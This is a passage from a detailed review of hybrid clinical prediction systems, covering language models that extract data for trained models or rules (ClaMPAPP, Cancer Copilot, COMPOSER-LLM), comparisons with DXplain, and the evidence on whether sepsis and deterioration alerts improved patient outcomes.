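HACHI uses a language model to write and answer questions, but the study did not compare its scores with a model that reads the notes and predicts the outcome directly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such models can predict well but argue that clinicians cannot easily interpret or audit them. A hospital would still want to know how much accuracy it gives up for a readable score.

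A study from another hospital gives a rough indication for kidney injury. In *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks*, Alba, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 84,875 notes written before surgery in St. Louis. About 13% of the patients developed kidney injury. Boosted trees on embeddings from BioGPT, a language model pretrained on biomedical articles, had an AUROC of 0.835. Fine-tuning on the surgical notes added at most 0.006 for this outcome, and training on all six complications in the study at once added at most another 0.008.

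These scores are far above HACHI's 0.73, but these patients were having every kind of surgery, not only general surgery. Ranking patients is easier when some have minor procedures and others have major ones. The St. Louis notes described the planned operation, and even GloVe, an older method that represents single words as lists of numbers, reached 0.81. This fits the UCSF anaesthetist's observation about the importance of the operation. A conventional model can do as well with structured data. In *Improved predictive models for acute kidney injury with IDEA*, a study of another group of surgical patients, a trained model had an AUROC of 0.84 before the operation and up to 0.87 with measurements taken during it.

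*GenAI exceeds clinical experts in predicting acute kidney injury* more directly compared expert-defined features with embeddings of the record's text, for children whose heart surgery required a heart-lung machine. Most of the embedding models did better than the experts' features. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of two of the three open models and lowered that of the third. Unlike the UCSF teams, the experts in this study did not revise their features in rounds, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Running both methods on the 1,600 surgical patients would show whether features revised through HACHI's rounds of review can match the embeddings.

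Feng and colleagues found that, once the questions were fixed, nonlinear models did no better than the simple weighted sum. Any accuracy that HACHI loses is therefore more likely to come from reducing a note of about 2,000 tokens to ten answers than from the weighted sum.

### From a balanced sample to ordinary patients

The team selected patients for the kidney data so that half had the outcome. This gives the program plenty of cases to learn from and need not distort the AUROC, but the predicted risks will be much too high for ordinary patients. If p is the true frequency of the outcome, adding log(p/(1 − p)) to the score before converting it to a probability corrects this. If 10% of patients have kidney injury, the correction subtracts about 2.2 from the score, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 10%. It works only if the sampled patients are typical of those with and without the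 outcome.

The head injury data also have a problem with how cases are found. A child usually needs a scan to be diagnosed with a brain injury, and doctors who follow PECARN are more likely to scan a child who passed out. They are therefore more likely to find a small bleed that would have gone unnoticed in another child. This would make loss of consciousness look more predictive than it is.

The answers to the score's questions could also change when they come from the bedside rather than from notes. A "no" in the training data may mean that the patient didn't have the symptom or that nobody wrote it down, whereas a doctor using the score would ask about each item. For example, the language model found a headache in 42% of the children's notes, but babies can't report one. The weights were fitted to what doctors chose to record, so they may not suit answers that doctors give when prompted.

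### How many hours, and whose

The teams spent one to two hours on each round of review, and three or four rounds were enough. UCSF's *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026) reports a total of less than eight hours and contrasts it with a process that often takes months. SNOW needed a similar amount of clinicians' time, about five hours.

The eight hours cover the reviews but don't appear to include gathering the data, tracing the transferred patients, or writing the code for the sign rule and the campus weights. The saving is an estimate because no one built the same scores by the traditional method.

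HACHI's developers sat on both teams and knew which parts of the program they could change. A hospital without them might have only rewritten the instructions, which would not have been enough to fix the gap at Mission Bay. Feng and colleagues say future work should test whether different teams arrive at similar scores. Their own sensitivity test covered only the writing style of the instructions, which mattered less than the uncertainty from the limited number of patients.

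All the patients and reviewers came from one institution. UCSF says the researchers plan to test the scores in real clinical settings. In a prospective test, doctors could answer the questions before anyone orders a scan, so later results could not affect the score.

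## Appendicitis and cancer work-up, where a language model reads and another program decides

A finished HACHI score needs no language model. Other hybrid pipelines use a language model on every patient, but only to read the record, and a trained model or a set of written rules makes the decision. ClaMPAPP works this way for children with suspected appendicitis, and Color Health's Cancer Copilot does so for the tests a patient needs before cancer treatment. COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis system, also has a language model read notes. The main attraction is that a clinician can check the values the language model passes on for the decision. At the hospital that supplied its training data, ClaMPAPP clearly beat language models working alone, but at a second hospital the best language models were probably better at telling which children had appendicitis. Cancer Copilot's reported accuracy of over 95%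 depends on the judgment of one doctor, who is employed by Color Health.

### From a child's notes to 36 variables

Appendicitis is hard to recognise in young children, and the appendix can burst if the diagnosis is late. Trained models predict appendicitis well from a table of symptoms, blood tests and ultrasound findings, but doctors write notes, so someone has to fill in the table. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) use Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, to fill in the table from the notes.

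The language model reads the text and fills in a fixed form with 36 entries, such as age, temperature, white cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. A short program then deletes any value outside plausible limits, such as 35 to 42 °C for temperature or 3 to 50 billion per litre for white cell count, instead of moving it to the nearest limit. XGBoost calculates the risk from the remaining values, and the language model writes a summary that shows the risk beside the extracted values.

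XGBoost can handle missing values because training gives every split in its trees a default branch for patients without that value. In the training table, a missing diameter may often mean that the sonographer could not find the appendix. If the language model overlooks a diameter that is in the text, the trees treat the child the same way, even though the appendix was measured.

One of the 36 entries is the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows while a child is waiting for a diagnosis. Children who have an operation probably stay longer, so this looks like data leakage. Bateni and Abdolali do not report a version without this entry.

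### ClaMPAPP against language models alone

Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on 202 other children from that hospital and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. Both hospitals had released tables rather than notes, so the researchers put each child's values into a template written in the first person, and Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the result to sound more natural. The language models that worked alone read the same texts and answered yes or no. The table lists missed cases first and false alarms second.

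| | Regensburg (86 with appendicitis, 116 without) | Düsseldorf (230 with, 71 without) | Regensburg, halves of text swapped | Düsseldorf, halves of text swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 / 28 | 15 / 43 | 0 / 39 | 17 / 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 21 / 47 | 57 / 31 | 41 / 65 | 44 / 40 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 7 / 43 | 67 / 16 | 19 / 79 | 36 / 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 / 34 | 78 / 10 | 19 / 57 | 41 / 20 |
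| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 / 26 | 76 / 13 | 31 / 53 | 44 / 28 |

In Regensburg, ClaMPAPP missed appendicitis in fewer children than any of these models and raised fewer false alarms than all but Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison with Llama is the most informative because ClaMPAPP uses the same small model only to fill in the form. Llama missed 21 cases when it made the diagnosis itself, and ClaMPAPP missed two.

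The Düsseldorf results are harder to interpret. ClaMPAPP missed far fewer cases than GPT-5.5 but raised more than four times as many false alarms, and any system can catch more cases by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms. ClaMPAPP's AUROC there was 0.804. If its scores follow bell curves, ClaMPAPP would catch about 55% of cases at a threshold that produced as few false alarms as GPT-5.5, which caught 66%. The language models might therefore have matched or beaten ClaMPAPP if the researchers had told them to flag any child with a modest risk. The Düsseldorf data don't support Bateni and Abdolali's conclusion that language models alone are unsuitable for this diagnosis.

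ClaMPAPP's AUROC fell from 0.982 in Regensburg to 0.804 at a second hospital. Some of that drop is the usual loss at a new hospital, and leakage may account for more of it if the two hospitals kept children as inpatients for different lengths of time.

The predicted risks were also poorly calibrated. The Regensburg results imply that a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 5%, which would help explain why the system missed so few children. In Düsseldorf the predictions were too extreme, and a predicted risk of 95% corresponded to a real risk of about 81%. Logistic recalibration corrected both problems, but the researchers fitted and tested it on the same children.

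### Text that is out of order, wrong or incomplete

To see whether the order of the facts matters, Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each template and had Llama rewrite it again. In Regensburg, the accuracy of o3-pro fell from 75% to 52% and that of GPT-5.5 from 75% to 62%, while ClaMPAPP's fell only from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, the same swap raised the accuracy of every language model in the table and lowered ClaMPAPP's from 81% to 76%, the same accuracy as calling every child there a case. The language models are sensitive to the form of the text, but the experiment doesn't show that ClaMPAPP is always less sensitive. Some of the changes in accuracy may also come from new mistakes Llama made in the second rewriting.

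Turning a table into text and back loses information even when the order stays the same. XGBoost on the original Regensburg table missed one case and raised 20 false alarms, while ClaMPAPP on the text missed two and raised 28. The Düsseldorf results don't show how the conversion affected accuracy, because all four of ClaMPAPP's counts there are identical to those of a different boosted-tree program on the original table. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.

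The researchers audited 31 rewritten Regensburg texts by hand and found 21 errors in about 620 checks (3.4%). Ten were omissions and seven were contradictions, and in one case a missing value had become a zero. Their printed example gives a girl "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is too low by a factor of a thousand. A language model that copies the 7.7 gets the right answer, but one that converts the units correctly gets a number that the plausibility check deletes.

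There is no similar audit of the extraction step, although the original tables would have made one easy. Real notes would be a harder test because they contain abbreviations, typing errors, contradictions and old text copied forward. The model that read these texts had also written them, following a template that mentioned nearly everything the form asks for. Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that this probably makes extraction look more reliable than it would be on real notes. The expert-prompted extraction at Stanford, by contrast, used real biopsy reports.

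### Color Health's editable rules

Patients usually need further scans and laboratory tests before they can start treatment for a new cancer, and many learn at their first oncology visit that some are missing. American guidelines set out which tests each patient needs, but they were updated more than 200 times in one year. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Color Health turned such guidelines into a program that a primary care doctor can use.

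OpenAI's o1 model first translates a guideline into a list of possible tests, a rule for each test and the questions that the rules depend on, and experts check the translation. For example, one rule recommends a panel of genetic tests for patients under 65 with breast cancer. For each patient, a language model answers the questions from the record with yes, no or unknown, and cites the sentences it used. The doctor corrects the answers, and ordinary code applies the rules. The doctor then reviews the recommended tests and whether the patient has already had them.

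The rules are kept in readable English beside their logical form, so an expert who disagrees with one can change it without changing the others. A fine-tuned model would need new training data to make the same change. Hospitals can also add their own rules to the national ones, although Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule may accidentally override part of a national one. Pathologists maintained the PEIRS rules in a similar way, but they had no language model to read the record.

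### What "above 95%" measures

UCSF supplied the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. The system processed each patient twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with everything before treatment. One primary care doctor reviewed all the output.

| | Answers about the patient | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Items the doctor changed | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
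| Changes that corrected a real error, by the company's later analysis | 1.3% of items | 4.2% of items |

The accuracy figures of 97.9% and 95.5% are the shares of answers that this doctor left unchanged. The doctor and all the lead researchers worked for Color Health, and nobody outside the company worked out the right answers independently. The doctor took a median of 5.2 minutes to approve the answers in a breast cancer case, which numbered about 89, or three and a half seconds each. That is enough time to glance at an explanation but not to search the record for something the language model missed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, would also raise the score.

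The 95.5% describes tests that the rules recommended *after* the doctor had corrected the answers. Accuracy without that first review would presumably be lower, but the study does not report it. Each plan had about 15 tests, so even at that rate the doctor made roughly two changes for every three plans.

Al-Dajani and colleagues found that 40% of the valid corrections to the answers concerned unjustified inferences, such as assuming that a woman over 50 had been through the menopause. Another 37% concerned dates and ages, which the language model worked out itself. The company can probably fix these errors, because a few lines of ordinary code would calculate an age correctly every time. The remaining 23% came from vaguely worded questions, and rewording a question fixes it for every later patient.

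The doctor changed some of the recommendations out of disagreement with the guideline. The rules recommended a whole-body scan for one patient because the record mentioned kidney failure and an enlarged heart, which counted as signs that other organs were involved. The doctor removed the scan because the cancer had not caused either condition.

### Trained models that advise a language model

The roles can also be reversed, with the language model making the final estimate after it receives a trained model's result. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, tried this on 767 lung cancer patients at a Beijing hospital. Surgeons had found cancer in the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest in 104 of them. Doctors need to know this before surgery because such patients may need drug treatment first.

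The team trained three conventional models and a small transformer on 26 features, including some that came from scan reports and that a clinician had reviewed. They gave the language model the patient's data, including the scan report, and one trained model's predicted probability. They asked it to make its own estimate first, then revise it based on that probability and how common such spread is. They ran each prompt five times and combined the answers. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three language models, with its five answers averaged. Average precision is one way to calculate AUPRC.

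| Trained model | AUROC alone | AUROC with GPT-5.4 nano | Average precision alone | Average precision with GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.387 | 0.420 |
| Random forest (many separate decision trees) | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.402 | 0.415 |
| Support vector machine | 0.749 | 0.767 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| Transformer | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.332 | 0.357 |

GPT-5.4 nano alone had an AUROC of 0.749 and an average precision of 0.335, so the combination did better than either part. The gains are consistent but small, at 0.013 to 0.029 in AUROC. Yu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of trained model, language model and averaging method, and picked the best ones on the same patients. The AUROC of 0.781 and average precision of 0.420 reported in the abstract come from two different combinations.

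Combining the four trained models gave 0.767, so the language model seems to add something. The study did not test the simpler option of averaging the language model's own estimate with the trained model's probability. If that worked equally well, the second half of the prompt would be unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues report that one clinician read 100 of the language model's explanations and gave 91 the top mark for reasoning. The predictions were far enough from perfect that some of those explanations must have supported misleading estimates, so a good explanation is a poor guide to whether the estimate is right.

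Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, tested confidence more directly. They trained XGBoost to predict kidney injury from Boston hospital records, then gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, data on 300 of the test patients. Some prompts included four solved examples, and some included the five features that had most influenced XGBoost's prediction for that patient, with the size and direction of each effect.

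| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| With XGBoost's top five features | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| With four examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 |
| XGBoost itself | 82.3% | – |

Given only patient data, Qwen predicted no kidney injury for every patient, although about half had it. Accuracy rose by 26 points with both kinds of help, but the confidence figure varied with the prompt's format and did not indicate whether an answer was right. Adding XGBoost's features to the basic prompt led Qwen to list the same features as important, but its predictions hardly changed.

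Even with the best prompt, Qwen scored seven points below XGBoost, although the prompt revealed some of XGBoost's features. Adding up the five effects would come close to XGBoost's own answer. The hospital would do better to use XGBoost alone. Dasula and colleagues also looked for patients on whom Qwen could help. Given only examples, Qwen matched XGBoost on cases where XGBoost's confidence was moderate (73.8% against 73.1%), but did much worse on the 35 patients where it was lowest (54.3% against 74.3%). Handing cases over according to XGBoost's confidence did not beat using XGBoost alone.

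A separate model that predicts whether Qwen is right worked better. It relies mainly on how far Qwen's list of important features differs from XGBoost's, and it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.254 to 0.080. That estimate comes from cross-validation on the same 300 patients, and the method requires running XGBoost as well. Qwen 2.5 7B is also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current large models.

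### DXplain and the language models of March 2024

A program built on written medical knowledge can also compete directly with a language model. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* dates one such program, DXplain, to 1984. DXplain holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and ranks them by how well they explain a patient's findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. The researchers work at the laboratory that develops DXplain.

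| Correct diagnosis among the top 25 | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 | 15 | 14 |
| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 | 23 | 21 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain also relied on people to prepare its input, because it accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team translated those marked by at least two doctors into DXplain's terms. The language models processed the case text without that preparation.

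The three doctors agreed almost completely on which findings a case contained but often disagreed on which were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three chose the same relevant finding only 20% of the time. When laboratory results were included, DXplain found 26 diagnoses using every finding and 23 using only the relevant ones, which suggests that a language model feeding such a system should pass on every finding it extracts.

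In six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, at least one language model listed the right diagnosis. Feldman and colleagues traced several misses to particular entries in DXplain. One disease profile lacked an antibody finding, and another counted three weeks of pain too heavily against aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). The team now wants to use a language model to extract the findings for DXplain, and reports promising early tests.

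The language models date from March 2024 and are now several generations old, so the comparison is not evidence about today's models. Newer models may still be weak at listing possible diagnoses, the task on which they compete with DXplain. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models accurate on final diagnoses but worse at this step. Their study did not include DXplain, and it too predates the current models, since it tested 21 models on 29 cases during 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

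### How an extraction error travels

ClaMPAPP filters out a wrong value only if the value is impossible. If a note gives a temperature of 101.3 °F and the language model copies the number without converting it to Celsius, the program deletes it, and XGBoost gets no temperature for a child with a high fever. If the language model instead records "no pain on coughing" as a yes, the value passes every check and raises or lowers the predicted risk by an amount that depends on the child's other values. The doctor who examined the child could spot the mistake by reading the extracted values in the summary, but a doctor in a hurry may look only at the risk.

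An error in a rule's input can leave the decision unchanged or make it wrong. Cancer Copilot gave one woman's age as 62 when she was 55, which did not affect the genetic testing rule because both ages are under 65. In another case it placed a 56-year-old above 65, which would have removed the test from the plan. The doctor caught this mistake at the first review, where the answer appeared beside its explanation. It would have been harder to see at the second review, because the test would have been missing from the plan, with no entry for the doctor to correct.

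When a language model is given a trained model's probability, any extraction error has already affected that probability and cannot be seen in it. Yu and colleagues' language models also received the scan report, so they could in principle detect that a high probability did not fit the patient, and the paper describes cases in which they lowered an estimate because the usual signs were absent. The kidney study is less reassuring, since Qwen repeated XGBoost's reasons almost word for word. The final number combines two sources, so a clinician who doubts it cannot easily tell which one was wrong.

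DXplain lets a user click on a diagnosis to see which findings support it, so a doctor can notice that one is missing. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department* (Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for people who have fainted. Language models process the emergency notes, and a decision tree whose branches doctors can follow makes the prediction. In 266 patients, the correlation between the system's classification and the doctors' verdict on whether the heart or blood vessels caused the fainting was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only someone who already knows the patient can spot a wrong input by reading the tree, so the safeguard helps the doctor at the bedside more than a reviewer who sees only the output.

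## Sepsis and deterioration alerts and what they did for patients

Nearly every study so far compared predictions with outcomes that had already happened. Most of the evidence on whether patients do better when staff act on predictions comes from alerts for sepsis and deterioration. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and deterioration is a rapid worsening that can end in intensive care or death. Hospitals have for years run trained models on structured records to warn of both. But *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency care, covered 11 studies, and only three measured what happened to patients.

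Studies at several hospitals found that fewer patients died after an alert went live, but most could not rule out other causes. The hospitals with the best results had also decided who would respond to an alert and how.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic, the electronic health record company, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

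One reason was that the model, a penalised logistic regression, used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the scans and blood tests that may have helped Comet flag cancers early, these orders mostly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, so the score rose for patients whose doctors needed no warning. Checking timestamps for data leakage would not reveal this problem, because the order is already in the record when the model runs.

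*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the sepsis model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUROCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which the commentary attributes to alert fatigue and workload as well as to the model.

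### What Epic changed in the second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted it. The old model, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one outperformed it at every site.

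| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second and third rows both use a threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases at each site, but their results differ because they count high scores differently. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes, so someone who stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 high scores. The second row counts these as one flagged patient, while the third counts each score separately and treats it as correct only if sepsis begins within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations use only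 the per-patient method, which makes models look better. Wong and colleagues showed that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

The last row matters most at Michigan. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. If those patients count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. That threshold also flags about 19% of all patients, close to the share the old model flagged there in 2021.

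The new version seems to have fixed the antibiotic problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The sites still differed a great deal, as the two campuses did during HACHI's development. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or send far too many alerts.

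By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saved lives.

### TREWS and prompt answers to alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how clinicians' feedback led the team to make the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. The alerts come somewhat later as a result, but a doctor who opens one has a finding to act on.

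TREWS screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Staff recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases. For patients who were not already on antibiotics, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures, with a sensitivity of 71% and 16.7% of alerts correct.

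TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer.

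The study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, though it is often called a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study can only estimate the benefit of responding promptly, and even that estimate is uncertain. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has a high fever and an obvious wound infection, while a patient with heart failure and a vague history may wait longer and be harder to treat. The analysis adjusts only for what is in the record, which may not include how puzzling the case was or whether the ward was short-staffed. A patient who died within three hours, before anyone opened the alert, would also count as a death in the slow group.

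### COMPOSER before and after its launch

COMPOSER, the neural network used at the University of California San Diego, uses vital signs, laboratory values, medicines and other illnesses to estimate every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, added a check that marks a patient as indeterminate if the data look unlike anything in training, for example because of a typing error. A high score sends an alert to the patient's nurse.

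Two emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after the launch among 6,217 patients with sepsis, using data from almost two years before it to about five months after. After the launch, the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) than the earlier data predicted, a relative reduction of 17%. Staff also gave the full set of recommended early treatments to about five more patients in every 100.

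The second result makes the first more believable because it shows a way the alert could have helped. But five more completed treatments seem unlikely to prevent nearly two deaths unless the alert also led staff to treat many other patients sooner. Something else may have changed at the same time. The period before launch included the worst waves of COVID-19, when hospitals were crowded and many patients with infections died.

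An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Under the definition in these studies, a patient has sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics and the organs show damage. Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients with sepsis (11%) die before the launch. Afterward, nurses' alerts lead doctors to test and treat another 150 people with milder illness, three of whom die. The death rate is now 113 out of 1,150, or 9.8%, which is about a tenth lower even though the alerts saved no one. A steady rate of sepsis diagnoses would count against this explanation, and Wong and colleagues found steady rates when their four sites switched models.

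### A language model for the uncertain cases

Most of COMPOSER's false alarms came from scores near its threshold. COMPOSER-LLM, built by Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, sends only those cases to a language model. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm directly, and a score below 0.5 triggers none. For scores in between, the open language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for signs such as fever, jaundice or low urine output. It answers yes or no for each sign three times, and the majority answer is used.

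The program then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. For each condition, it multiplies how common the condition is by the probability that a patient with it has each sign the language model found. Two doctors on the team helped to choose the signs. Suppose 15% of patients have sepsis and 10% have heart failure, fever occurs in 60% of sepsis cases and 5% of heart failure cases, and breathlessness occurs in 40% and 80%. For a feverish, breathless patient, sepsis gets 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.036 and heart failure gets 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.004, so sepsis is nine times as likely. The Leeds program for abdominal pain worked in much the same way, except that a doctor supplied the findings. The program raises a sepsis alarm if sepsis is among the top five conditions and the notes show a suspicion of bacterial infection.

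| Emergency patients, October to December 2023 | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were correct | False alarms a day in a 20-bed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 17.8 |
| With the likelihood of sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 10.1 |
| With the ranked list of conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 4.2 |
| Language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | – |

The full system cut false alarms by about three quarters and caught almost as many cases. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral whether an uncertain patient had sepsis, the system caught fewer than half as many. As with ClaMPAPP, a small language model was more useful for reading than for deciding. From May to mid-June 2024, the system ran silently on live records, including unfinished notes, and did about as well. Among 754 patients, 58.2% of its alarms were correct. No nurse saw these alarms, so the study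 could not show whether they affected survival.

The fall in false alarms is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers used different rules for patients with and without sepsis. They counted an alarm as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions listed for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis was ranked first for a patient who did not. If sepsis came third for a patient without it, the alarm would go off on the ward but would not count as false in the study. The version in the second row has no ranked list, so its 43% reduction is a safer estimate. The researchers also included only patients whose COMPOSER score had reached 0.5 at least once, so the 72% leaves out anyone with sepsis who never reached that score.

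Two doctors on the team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the alarms were useful anyway. But for uncertain scores, the alarm required a suspicion of infection in the notes, so the reviewers were bound to find it often. Like the first Epic model's alarms, alarms based on the notes may also tell doctors little that is new, because the notes record what doctors already think. The researchers limited this problem by excluding patients who had already received antibiotics.

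### Alerts that call the rapid response team

Some hospitals send the alert directly to a rapid response team, critical care clinicians who come to the bedside of a patient who is getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey did this with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee from several professions began testing the index in February 2023, found it too sensitive and adjusted it. The committee set the highest alert level at a score of 60 and decided to send these alerts to the response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse.

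Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises results that Thomas Nahass and colleagues published in 2026. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the AI tool to 18.6% afterwards. Response teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

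This was another before-and-after comparison. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. Even the adjusted effect is surprisingly large. An 18% reduction in the odds would mean about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the response teams saw only about 12 more patients per 100. The teams would have had to prevent one death for about every four extra patients they saw, unless the alerts also brought them sooner to patients they would have seen anyway. The hospitals had also trained their staff and were watching the system closely during the same period, and the researchers think the benefit came from all of these measures together.

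*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index at Stanford with a stronger design, covering 9,938 patients on four general medical units. An alert prompted the nurse and doctor to discuss the patient together. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The combined rate of response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold.

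In New Jersey, the alerts increased response team calls, and the hospitals counted this as success. At Stanford, fewer calls were part of the success, because ward staff were meant to act before a call was necessary. A change in the number of calls is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what staff are supposed to do after an alert. The Stanford outcome is also weaker because the staff who saw the alerts decided whether to call the team. The Stanford result applies only to patients near the alert threshold, and the sickest patients are well above it.

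### Where machine learning beats a bedside score

Nurses in many countries already use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which needs no trained model and gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Edelson (2024) compared six warning scores on the same task. A machine-learning model performed best, with an AUROC of 0.895. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.831 and the second-highest share of correct alarms. The Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808 and the lowest share of correct alarms.

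*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, November 2026) reported on a Danish study newly published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, an earlier version of which is the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits*. The researchers used about two million admissions to 15 hospitals to predict death within 24 hours. They compared NEWS with an XGBoost model that also used laboratory values, age, sex and sentence embeddings of the patient's medical history. XGBoost ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.902 for NEWS.

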